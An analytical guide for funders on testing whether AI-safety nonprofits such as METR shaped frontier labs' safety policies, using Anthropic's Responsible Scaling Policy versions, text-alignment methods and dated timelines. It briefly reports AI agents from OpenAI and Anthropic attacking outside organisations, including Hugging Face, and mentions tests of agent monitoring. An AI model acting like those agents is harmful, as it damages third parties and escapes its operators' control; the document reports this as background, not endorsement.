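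A funder should ask for the dated list of recommendations exactly as the organisation sent it to the lab. If the organisation compiles the list after the lab has published its policy, it can leave out recommendations the lab didn't adopt. The funder and the organisation also need to agree in advance on what counts as a recommendation. For instance, METR's *Published company policies* links to sample safety frameworks that METR wrote and describes as "illustrative only". If a lab's next policy resembles one of them, METR could reasonably mention it, but the count should then also include every clause in those samples that no lab adopted.

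## Comparing a lab's policy texts before and after

Once a funder has the organisation's full list of recommendations, they can compare it with what the lab published. This method, called document tracing, follows an idea through dated texts, from the organisation's drafts to the lab's policy. Its great advantage is that nobody at the lab has to cooperate. The funder collects every version of the policy, then the organisation's dated texts, marks what changed between versions of the policy, and codes each change by how closely it resembles the organisation's earlier proposals.

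### Collecting the texts

Anthropic's policy texts are easy to collect. METR has archived nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 of September 2023 to version 3.4 of July 2026. Anthropic also publishes its own list, which includes redlines (copies marking every change from the previous text) for some versions. In spring 2026, it offered them only for versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2, all small updates. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed far more but had no redlines, so a funder would have to make those comparisons themselves. For labs that keep no such list, web archives are the best source. Saving a dated copy of each text is worthwhile because a lab can edit a page without announcing it.

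Changelogs save time, but labs write them and can leave out important changes. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. The summary on its website mentioned only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic admitted dropping the promise, and explained why, in the changelog at the back of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The same changelog's entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long. It describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation, but doesn't mention that a pledge to pause was removed.

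The organisation's texts need the same care. METR's *Updates* lists its publications by date back to June 2023, but such a list gives the date of first publication, not of later edits. METR edited its September 2023 post on responsible scaling policies a month after publishing it, because readers worried that it seemed to present the policies as a substitute for regulation. A funder who dates today's text to September may think that wording added in October was there from the start. METR notes the edit in the post and links to the original, but other organisations may not. The funder should also ask for texts that the organisation never published, since drafts often circulate privately before publication.

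### Marking and coding the changes

The funder should compare the texts clause by clause, because a paragraph in a safety policy often contains several promises that change separately. For each clause, the funder notes whether the lab added, removed, strengthened or weakened it, then gives the change one of four codes.

- Copied wording: the lab's text repeats a run of the organisation's words that is too long or too odd to be a coincidence.
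- Same structure: the words differ, but the same parts stand in the same relation, such as a particular test result that triggers a particular safeguard.
- Same idea: the lab pursues the same aim by some other arrangement.
- Unrelated: nothing in the organisation's texts corresponds to the change.

The funder should also record whether the change moved the policy towards the organisation's proposal or away from it. Otherwise, if a lab weakens a clause on the subject the organisation wrote about, the change will look like a success for the organisation.

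"Same idea" is the code that people abuse. Almost any improvement to a safety policy shares an aim with almost any proposal for improving it. To guard against this, two people can code the changes separately, without knowing which proposals came from the grantee. Suppose they agree on 42 of 50 changes, or 84%. If most changes are obviously unrelated, they might have agreed on 60% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

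κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.6

That is respectable but leaves plenty of room for dispute, and most of the dispute will probably be over "same idea".

A second check is to mix in proposals from organisations that never had contact with the lab. Suppose the coders match 7 of 20 policy changes to proposals from a hypothetical Harbour Institute. If they also match 6 of the 20 to proposals from one of the other organisations, the Institute's 7 matches are very weak evidence that it influenced the lab.

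### What software can find

Political scientists have automated part of this work to study copied laws. The simplest method breaks each text into every run of, say, five consecutive words and counts the runs that two texts share. Suppose the Harbour Institute proposes that labs should "report serious security incidents to the board within 72 hours of discovery". Those twelve words contain eight runs of five. If a lab writes that it will "report serious security incidents to the board within three days of discovery", it shares four of the eight. The other four don't match because the lab changed "72 hours" to "three days".

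Local alignment copes better with small edits. Biologists developed it to find related stretches in DNA and proteins, and the standard version is the Smith–Waterman algorithm. It goes through two texts word by word and keeps a score *H*(*i*, *j*) for the best matching passage that ends at word *i* of one and word *j* of the other:

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max { 0, *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*, *H*(*i*−1, *j*) − *g*, *H*(*i*, *j*−1) − *g* }

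Here *s* is a reward if the two words match and a penalty if they differ, and *g* is the penalty for skipping a word in either text. The zero lets the score restart anywhere, so one copied paragraph stands out even in forty pages of unrelated text. With a reward of 2 and penalties of 1, the Institute's sentence and the lab's have ten words that match and two that differ, which gives a score of 10 × 2 − 2 = 18. Stopping before "72 hours" would have scored only 16, so the algorithm treats the whole sentence as one borrowed passage.

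*Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) used text alignment to study the US Congress, where very few bills become law but those that do often carry language from other bills. It compared sections of bills with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, and traced passages in the act to bills that had never passed on their own. Counting a legislator's enacted bills would miss that kind of success, much as counting how often a lab's policy names a nonprofit would miss language the lab adopted without naming it.

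Other researchers have looked for text in state bills that matches model bills, which interest groups draft for state legislators to introduce. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess et al., 2016) used a search engine to pick out pairs of documents likely to share text, and ran the slower text alignment only on those. It found 14,137 cases of text shared between model bills and state bills, and 45,405 between pairs of state bills. In 2019 *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and that more than 2,100 had become law.

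These numbers are impressive, but copying is unusually easy to detect in state legislation. Legislators often have few staff, and the groups write model bills for others to copy. A lab has lawyers, a policy team and a house style, and good reason to rewrite what it borrows. If the lab had written "staff must tell directors about major breaches no later than three days after finding them", it would have adopted most of the Institute's proposal, but both methods would have given a score of zero because the two texts share no words.

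The same is true of real texts. In its 2023 post, METR, then called ARC Evals, wanted labs to state the point at which it becomes "too dangerous to continue deploying AI systems and/or scaling up AI capabilities". Anthropic's first policy includes a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The ideas are very close, and Anthropic acknowledged ARC Evals' help, but the two phrases share no two consecutive words.

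Newer software can compare the meaning of passages instead of their words, and will catch many paraphrases. But it can't show whether a lab paraphrased an organisation's text or reached the same idea independently, which is what the funder wants to know. Software is still useful for quickly finding a copied sentence that a tired reader missed, and for searching a large collection for earlier sources of a phrase. Frontier safety policies are few enough to read, however, and a funder who finds no copied wording has learned little about influence.

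### How much a match is worth

When the wording doesn't settle whether an organisation influenced a policy, the funder has to judge how surprising the resemblance is. A resemblance is stronger evidence if it involves a distinctive feature, meaning a phrase, threshold or structure that few independent authors would have chosen. The likelihood ratio measures that strength. It is the probability that the policy would have the feature if the organisation influenced it, divided by the probability that it would have the feature anyway. The first probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the second. The funder can estimate the second from how often the feature appears in comparable policies.

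| Comparable policies with the feature | Estimated chance without influence | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 83% | 1.2 | at most 55% |
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 3 | at most 75% |
| 1 of 12 | 8% | 12 | at most 92% |

These ratios are ceilings because they assume that a lab under the organisation's influence would certainly have taken up the feature. If it would have done so only 30% of the time, the ratio in the bottom row falls from 12 to 3.6. Twelve policies are also a very small sample. If one of them has the feature, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such policies that have it extends to 38%, which would lower the ceiling to 2.6. Finding the feature in none of the twelve doesn't prove the claim either. A common correction adds one imaginary policy with the feature and one without, giving a rate of 1 in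 14 and a ceiling of 14.

Multiplying the ratios for several features works only if the features are independent, and parts of a safety policy come in groups. A lab that decides to set capability thresholds will also need tests for them and a rule for what happens when a model crosses one, whoever suggested the thresholds. If each of these three features had a ratio of 12, multiplying them would give 1,728, which overstates the evidence.

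The comparison set should exclude other labs that the organisation advised. Suppose a feature appears in 4 of 12 other labs' policies, and the Harbour Institute advised three of those four labs. If they stay in the set, the ceiling is 12/4, or 3, because the Institute's success elsewhere counts as evidence that the feature is commonplace. Without them, the feature appears in 1 of 9 policies and the ceiling rises to 9. The funder needs the list of advised labs before counting, since an organisation that sees the count first will be tempted to add matching labs to its list.

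For METR, this leaves few labs for comparison. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. One is Anthropic, the lab in question, and METR has partnered with four of the others (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) to pilot risk assessments. Piloting an assessment isn't the same as advising on a policy, but it is close enough to make those four doubtful comparisons. The remaining seven are Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, xAI and NVIDIA. METR offers help with safety policies to any frontier lab that wants it, so the funder would have to ask whether any of the seven received it. All seven also published after Anthropic and could have borrowed from its policy directly.

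### The first responsible scaling policy

METR's claim to have introduced the frontier safety policy is a good test of this method, because METR and the lab published texts in the same month and the lab thanked METR in print.

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and ARC Evals published its post on 26 September, so Anthropic can't have got the idea from the post. In a footnote, ARC Evals listed an Anthropic blog post among existing discussions of responsible scaling, along with a press release by a California state senator and a speech by the UK's technology secretary. A reader going by publication dates alone might conclude that ARC Evals was following Anthropic.

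Anthropic's acknowledgements, by contrast, suggest that ARC Evals did influence its policy. Anthropic's announcement of the policy credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" a broader framework "which inspired our approach", and singled out its help with tests for autonomous capabilities. In the policy itself, Anthropic (2023) described that framework as still being developed by ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, who founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, and gave thanks for "substantial advice and collaboration".

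Anthropic's thanks to ARC Evals are better evidence of influence than most corporate thanks, which are often just polite. Anthropic could have claimed the idea as its own, but it named ARC Evals as the originator at the time. This is strong evidence that the idea reached Anthropic and that staff there used it, though it doesn't establish what they would have written otherwise. The policy also credits emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US in the same sentence as ARC Evals, but the announcement's closing thanks don't. A nonprofit that quoted only the announcement would therefore leave out the government proposals.

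ARC Evals' post lists five components of a good policy. Set beside Anthropic's version 1.0, they might be coded like this:

| Component in ARC Evals' post | Anthropic's version 1.0 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: which dangerous capabilities make further scaling unsafe | "ASL-3", a level defined by substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse or by early signs of autonomous replication | Same structure |
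| Protections: what is needed to contain the risk | Separate measures for storing a model and for deploying it | Same structure |
| Evaluation: how to catch early warning signs | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | Same idea |
| Response: willingness to pause | Pause training if the safeguards for the next level are not ready | Same structure |
| Accountability: verification, outside critique, no rushed changes | Board approval of changes, quarterly internal reports, publication of results where possible | Same idea, in part |

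("Effective compute" is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in technique.)

In the second row, ARC Evals uses an example about biological weapons to separate measures against misuse by users from security against theft of the model. It says a lab without the first should not deploy the model, and a lab without the second should stop developing more capable ones. Anthropic's policy makes the same division, which it calls deployment and containment, with much the same consequences. Two organisations could arrive at this independently, since misuse and theft are obviously different dangers, but it's a closer match than a shared belief in testing.

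The last row shows that ARC Evals wanted outsiders to be able to check compliance and criticise the policy. Anthropic's firm commitments were mostly internal, and it mentioned external audits only in its early guesses about a later safety level.

Several other parts of the policy came from other sources. Anthropic modelled the safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. The security measures drew on a forthcoming report by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, and many of the measures for current models overlapped with voluntary commitments that companies had made at the White House in July. ARC Evals' clearest contribution was the test for autonomous replication, a model's ability to gather resources and copy itself. Anthropic said it had developed these evaluations in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. A model would reach the threshold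 by passing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task. But ARC Evals itself noted in its post that companies had already promised the White House to test for self-replication, so that promise is another possible source of the test.

No other lab had published such a policy in September 2023, so there was also nothing to compare the first one with, and the arithmetic above can't be applied to it. The claim that ARC Evals influenced Anthropic rests mainly on the acknowledgement and less on the textual resemblance.

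A funder also needs to distinguish the proposal from the policy. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2023 complaint about this from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. He felt that people kept conflating the one real policy, Anthropic's, with an ideal version in the minds of people at ARC Evals. An organisation invites the same confusion when it talks about "our framework" and points to a lab's weaker text.

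### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and everyone after

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR compared both with Anthropic's policy in August 2024 and found that all three named the threats they covered, provided for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, and expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. These shared elements cover much of ARC Evals' list. But METR was looking for common elements, and a funder assessing influence should look just as hard for differences.

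One small feature may help show how the ideas reached OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both labs, like Anthropic, tied their tests to growth in effective compute, though Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, OpenAI a doubling and Google DeepMind a sixfold increase. ARC Evals' post doesn't mention effective compute, which suggests that the later labs had read Anthropic's policy or that people at all three labs were talking to each other. But the feature could also have come from the separate guide with sample language that ARC Evals published alongside the post, so a funder would need to check that guide before relying on this evidence.

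Anthropic believes that it was the source. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its policy had encouraged other companies, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight. The explanation doesn't mention ARC Evals or METR. METR says that many developers adopted policies built on its idea. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic got the idea from ARC Evals and the other companies got it from Anthropic, but a donor who gave both organisations full credit would count the same change twice.

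Similarities between policies are much weaker evidence of anyone's influence after May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to evaluate their models for severe risks and to mitigate those risks, and four more companies joined later. Nine of the twelve companies on METR's list published their policies after Seoul. To show influence, a nonprofit that advised one of the nine would have to point to a feature of its policy that the Seoul text did not already ask for. But signing wasn't enough to produce a policy. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no published safety framework in late 2025. Something else must have led the other companies to publish, possibly an outside adviser.

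The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now all push large developers towards publishing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The funder should therefore include the text of each such law or code in the comparison, and mark a clause in the lab's policy as explained if one of them already required it when the lab wrote the clause.

Even this can go wrong, because labs' policies also shape laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the labs' frameworks as a foundation for these three sets of rules. METR also has a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. If one of METR's ideas reached a lab through the EU code, a funder who treated the code purely as a rival explanation would wrongly deny METR the credit.

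Templates make it even harder to tell where a policy's wording came from. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is the closest thing the field has to a standard template, and METR released it into the public domain for anyone to reuse. It draws mainly on the EU code and secondly on METR's own comparison of labs' policies. If a new lab pasted in a paragraph, software would report a near-perfect match with METR, even though the wording might have come from the EU code or Anthropic. The match would be good evidence that the lab used METR's template, but not that METR came up with the idea. To find the source, a checker has to trace each matching passage back to its earliest appearance in any of the texts, which is tedious.

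### Whether the lab follows the text, and for how long

Even if the match is real and the organisation caused it, the lab may not do what it wrote. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls. It had completed its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, which the text arguably required. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and in one domain the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

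None of the lapses Anthropic reported in following its policy is scandalous, and the company deserves credit for publishing them. But outsiders learned of them because Anthropic chose to disclose them, and comparing policy texts would never have revealed the techniques missing from its evaluations. Anthropic also fixed some of the problems by changing the rules, allowing six months between evaluations instead of three. However, it did put its ASL-3 safeguards into operation in May 2025, and it says the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. A funder should look for changes in practice like these before accepting a policy clause as a result.

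Clauses also expire. Tracing a few features of version 1.0 through the later versions gives a mixed picture.

| Feature of the 2023 policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication triggers stronger safeguards | Became a "checkpoint" for further evaluation in October 2024 |
| Tests for the next level defined in advance | Dropped in March 2025 |
| Pledge to pause when safeguards fall behind | Dropped as a unilateral commitment in February 2026 |
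| A named officer responsible for the policy | Still there in July 2026 |

The first row shows the part of the policy that most clearly came from ARC Evals, which remained a trigger for about thirteen months. Anthropic said it no longer thought these capabilities, at the level it had first set, required the stronger safeguards. METR's staff may well have agreed by then, so a funder should ask whether the organisation still wanted the clause when the lab removed it.

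The pledge to pause matters more. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outran its safeguards. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says that Anthropic can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It promises to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic needs time to match them. The company argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

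In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. The current text says that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which replaces an earlier commitment with a statement of intent.

ARC Evals' 2023 post proposed a general duty to pause, but also suggested an exception. A lab could keep scaling if it thought the risk from competitors was unacceptably high and it had exhausted the alternatives, provided it said openly that its scaling was no longer safe. A careless coder could therefore match the post to both the pledge in version 1.0 and its removal in version 3.0, and credit ARC Evals with influencing both. The second match is only partial, because version 3.0 makes the duty itself depend on competitors instead of adding an exception to it. Still, when an organisation's texts allow for both outcomes, a match with either one is weak evidence of influence.

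Other parts of version 3.0 moved closer to the 2023 post. Anthropic now requires an outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances, and roughly once a year a third party is to check whether it followed its own procedures. ARC Evals had asked for that kind of scrutiny under accountability, where version 1.0 was weakest. A donor who hears about only the outside reviews or only the pause will get a misleading picture. On the pause, ARC Evals could claim at most a share of the credit for a written commitment that stood for 29 months.

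## Building a timeline of adoption

A close match between a lab's policy and an organisation's proposal doesn't show which came first. To find out, a funder has to date the steps between them, most of which happen before anyone publishes anything. The funder can look for seven dates: the first draft containing the idea, the first time the organisation shared it privately with someone at the lab, any meetings about it, its publication, the lab's internal decision, the lab's announcement, and the first use. The funder records the source and precision of each date.

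The Harbour Institute, the invented nonprofit from earlier, claims that it persuaded Lab A to accept outside review of its risk reports. Its timeline might look like this:

| Event | Date | Source | How exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft with the proposal | 17 January | Version history of the Institute's document | To the minute |
| First private sharing | 9 March | Email to Lab A's head of safety policy | To the minute |
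| Publication | 25 March | Archived copy of the Institute's website | To the day |
| Meetings | 2 April, and another "in spring" | A calendar entry; the director's memory | To the day; within three months |
| Internal decision | June | A conversation with the head of safety policy | To the month |
| Lab's announcement | 14 September | Lab A's website | To the day |
| First use in practice | By 3 December | The first published outside review | Latest possible date only |

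The funder can write each inexact date as a range, from the earliest day the event could have happened to the latest, and conclude that one event came before another only if their ranges don't overlap. For example, a meeting "in spring" came before a decision in June. If the director had instead said the meeting was "around the start of summer", the ranges would overlap and the order would be unclear.

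The date of the lab's internal decision matters most, because nothing the Institute did after that date can have caused the decision. It is also the hardest to get. Lab staff who can't share minutes may still answer a narrower question, such as whether the leadership had already agreed to outside review when the Institute's email arrived on 9 March. The lab may also have made several decisions. If the leadership agreed to the principle in February and settled the wording in June, an email in March could have influenced only the wording.

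### Why publication dates mislead

Ideas circulate privately between labs and nonprofits, so a lab's policy can appear before the outside text that inspired it, as Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy did by a week. A funder who relies only on publication dates will reject some true claims of influence.

Sometimes a safety organisation influences a lab before either publishes anything. When METR (2025) published its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, its exchanges with the company had already led to revisions, so the review's publication date is only the latest date on which METR could have suggested them.

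An organisation can also publish a recommendation just before a change it knows is coming. Suppose the Harbour Institute had never emailed anyone, but heard from a friend at Lab A in August that the company was about to announce outside review. If the institute published a call for outside review on 1 September and Lab A made its announcement two weeks later, the public dates would be consistent with a false claim of influence.

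A funder should always ask what an organisation knew about the lab's plans when it published a recommendation, and whether it had recommended the same thing before it learned of them. An organisation may have innocent reasons for writing about a change in advance, as METR openly did in its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

This question matters more as organisations gain more access to labs. METR now has a team inside Anthropic, which may well hear about policy changes months before the public does. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see that team's work. The separation exists to protect confidential information, but it also helps a funder, because a recommendation from METR staff outside the team is less likely to rest on advance knowledge of a lab's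 plans.

### How little the order of events proves

Suppose a lab revises its policy every six months and an organisation publishes a report on a random date. The wait until the next revision is then equally likely to be any length from zero to six months, so

P(revision within 3 months) = 3 ÷ 6 = 50%

If a lab revises its policy every six months, an organisation that nobody at the lab has heard of can correctly say, half the time, that the lab revised its policy within three months after the organisation's report. If the organisation watches four labs with independent six-month schedules, the chance that at least one revises its policy within those three months is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

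The probability of a revision within three months might be, say, 90% if the organisation did influence the lab, and 50% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, which raises a funder's belief in the claim from 50% to 64%. This increase is modest, although donors often treat such timing as the main evidence. The calculation also assumes that the revision concerned the subject of the report.

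Real schedules can make timing even less helpful as evidence of influence. Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026, so a report published that March would very probably have preceded a revision by less than three months. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company also plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. At that pace, anyone who criticises one risk report on a random date will see another within three months at least half the time.

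Organisations that publish frequently have the same advantage. METR lists 14 publications from 17 February to 5 November 2026, and its *Featured Research* adds two large reports from May and August. On about 91% of the days in that period, a lab announcement would have come within 30 days after a METR publication, though not all of the publications contained recommendations (one was a funding update).

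The order of events is stronger evidence of influence when the lab departs from its schedule. If Lab A revises its policy every January and July but issues a special amendment in March, three weeks after an organisation's report, something must have made it act early, though the funder still has to find out whether it was the report.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

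Six months earlier, METR had published an account of what looks like a small trial of this. One of its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents, and the work contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May. A donor who knew about the visit and the commitment could easily conclude that the first caused the second.

METR doesn't seem to make that claim. In its spring progress report, published before the commitment, METR didn't credit the visit with any policy change at Anthropic. Nor does it take credit for the commitment in any of the summaries in its list of publications up to 5 November. Still, it is the kind of claim a less careful organisation would make, and there are enough public dates to test it.

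| Date | Event | Source | How exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic starts building a three-tier system of outside evaluators | Anthropic's account in October 2026 | Within a year, and given afterwards |
| 26 March 2026 | METR describes its visit to Anthropic | METR's website | Publication to the day; start of the visit unclear |
| 19 May | METR publishes its *Frontier Risk Report* | METR's website | To the day |
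| July | The public learns that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations | The companies' disclosures | Some attacks happened months earlier |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish an open letter; METR sets out the access that investigators need | The letter; METR's website | To the day, but drafting began earlier |
| 9 September | Anthropic says that METR will investigate its incidents | Anthropic's post | Announcement to the day; signing unknown |
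| 12 September | Amodei makes the commitment and OpenAI pledges to match it | Amodei's essay; Altman's post | Announcement to the day; decisions unknown |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that six METR staff have employee-level access | Anthropic's post | Announcement to the day; start unknown |
| 20 and 22 October | METR publishes a review of an Anthropic risk report and an account of tests at OpenAI | METR's website | Publication to the day; start of the work unknown |

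The table has no date for the decision at either company. People who argue about what caused the commitment are therefore arguing about the period before 12 September without knowing when in that period Anthropic decided.

The first row is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic, when announcing METR's new access, described it as the most advanced step in a system it had been building since the previous year. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier. If Anthropic began building this system in 2025, the visit METR described in March probably came too late to have prompted it.

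The visit may even have resulted from the plan. An Anthropic employee had initiated the collaboration, which would make sense if the company was already looking for ways to bring in evaluators.

But "since last year" is vague, and Anthropic said it after the event, so it doesn't establish that employee-level access was part of the plan in 2025. Anthropic may have begun with narrow reviews and added the top tier after seeing METR's researcher at work. METR could also have influenced the system before the visit, since it was already reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments in 2025.

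### Testing the claim against its rivals

The visit might plausibly have mattered because an Anthropic employee had earlier doubted, in an online discussion, that any third party could yet carry out a strong audit. A METR researcher who worked inside the company for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities would be good evidence against that view. Amodei also gave METR as his example of an embedded evaluator, but this is weak evidence that the visit persuaded Anthropic, because METR was already the obvious example. If he would have named METR 90% of the time had the visit persuaded Anthropic, and 70% of the time otherwise, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3.

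The summer's events explain the timing better than the visit, which alone doesn't explain why Anthropic would wait from March until September. Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He presented embedded evaluators as the way to verify that companies keep their promises about pace. His stated reasons may not be his real ones, but they fit the dates.

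The funder needs to know when Anthropic's leadership learned of the incidents. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes a January 2026 attack that Anthropic had only recently discovered when it published its post in September. That attack can't have influenced any decision the company made in the spring.

The same post disclosed that Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents. The company had therefore agreed to outside investigation at least three days before the essay, which makes the essay less of a change than it seemed. The agreement also supports a different claim of influence for METR, which had set out what such investigations require on 28 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would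 need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. That request came closer to the September commitment than the visit did, although METR was asking for access after an incident and Amodei promised permanent access.

The case for influence is even stronger for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August. Amodei linked to it when he described how the agents had behaved. This is direct evidence that METR's work reached him and that he used it in his argument, which is more than the public record shows for the visit. A funder who asked only about the visit would miss this evidence.

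Anthropic was also under pressure from people inside the industry. In July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to IFP, a think tank. Amodei used the same word in his title six weeks later. But the employees asked for international coordination, which is much closer to the third step of Amodei's plan than to the first. A few days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls Coxon the tipping point for the wave of calls to slow down. That is an observer's opinion after the fact, but the resignation could explain why Amodei published when he did.

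The idea may have come from banking. Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Anyone who knew about bank supervision could have proposed the same thing for AI. A METR staff member also had the idea early, suggesting in another online discussion that an embedded METR employee could observe a lab's processes. A funder would need to find out the date of that suggestion and whether anyone made it to Anthropic directly.

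Commercial motives are harder to date. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share offering. Investors may like a company that others inspect. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report on the Hugging Face attack, complained that OpenAI got good publicity from letting investigators in without facing truly independent scrutiny. The same motive could apply to Anthropic, though it gave up more control than it needed to for publicity. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

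On this evidence, the claim that METR's visit caused the commitment is weak. Plausibly, the visit made Anthropic more confident about letting evaluators in, while the incidents and pressure from employees determined when it said so publicly. The best test would be to check a dated version of Anthropic's three-tier plan from before March 2026. The claim would have little support if that version already included employee-level access, but would be much stronger if the top tier appeared only after the visit.

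OpenAI's pledge is even harder to credit to the visit. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was matching Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic (Amodei, 2026). He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), so OpenAI may already have been close to a similar decision.

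The date of first use is also unclear. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators "since" his September essay. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying in early November that colleagues had been working on a "deep-access investigation" at Anthropic "for the last few months". If she meant three months, the work began in August, before the commitment. The two statements are compatible if the investigation started under an older arrangement. A funder could check this by asking for the date of the first agreement.

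It would be a mistake to count either of METR's October publications as a result of the September promises without checking. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's August risk report only five days after the company announced the new access, so it must have done much of the work beforehand. It had reviewed several earlier risk reports without such access. Two days after publishing the August report review, METR published an account of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Negotiation and writing would have taken time, so OpenAI could have agreed to the test before Altman made his pledge.

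### Records that fix dates in advance

Most of these uncertainties would be smaller if someone had written down the relevant dates at the time. A funder can't make a lab record them, but it can ask its grantees to, ideally from the first day of the grant.

The simplest record is a log in which staff note each time they send something to a lab or meet someone there, with the date, who was involved, what they asked for, how the lab responded and what they expect to happen next. The funder should receive a copy every month or quarter so that nobody can change the entries unnoticed. The log has to include failed requests, because a list of successes doesn't show how often requests failed. If a confidentiality agreement forbids details, an entry such as "9 March: sent four pages of comments to Lab A's policy team" is still useful, if the agreement allows that much.

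Grantees can also lodge drafts with the funder before publishing them or sending them to a lab. If a draft is too sensitive to share, the grantee can send its cryptographic hash instead, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing one comma produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the draft from the hash. When the grantee reveals the draft, the funder recomputes the hash, and if the two match, the text existed on the date the funder received the original. A grantee could lodge twenty drafts and reveal only the one that matched the lab's policy, so the funder should record how many drafts each grantee lodges.

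Emails and calendars create records without any extra effort. The sender's computer supplies the date at the top of an email, but the servers that handle the message add their own times to the header, so it's worth keeping the original email and not just a screenshot or forwarded copy. A calendar entry is weaker evidence, since it shows that people planned to meet but not that they did, or what they discussed. Notes from the same day can supply much of that missing information.

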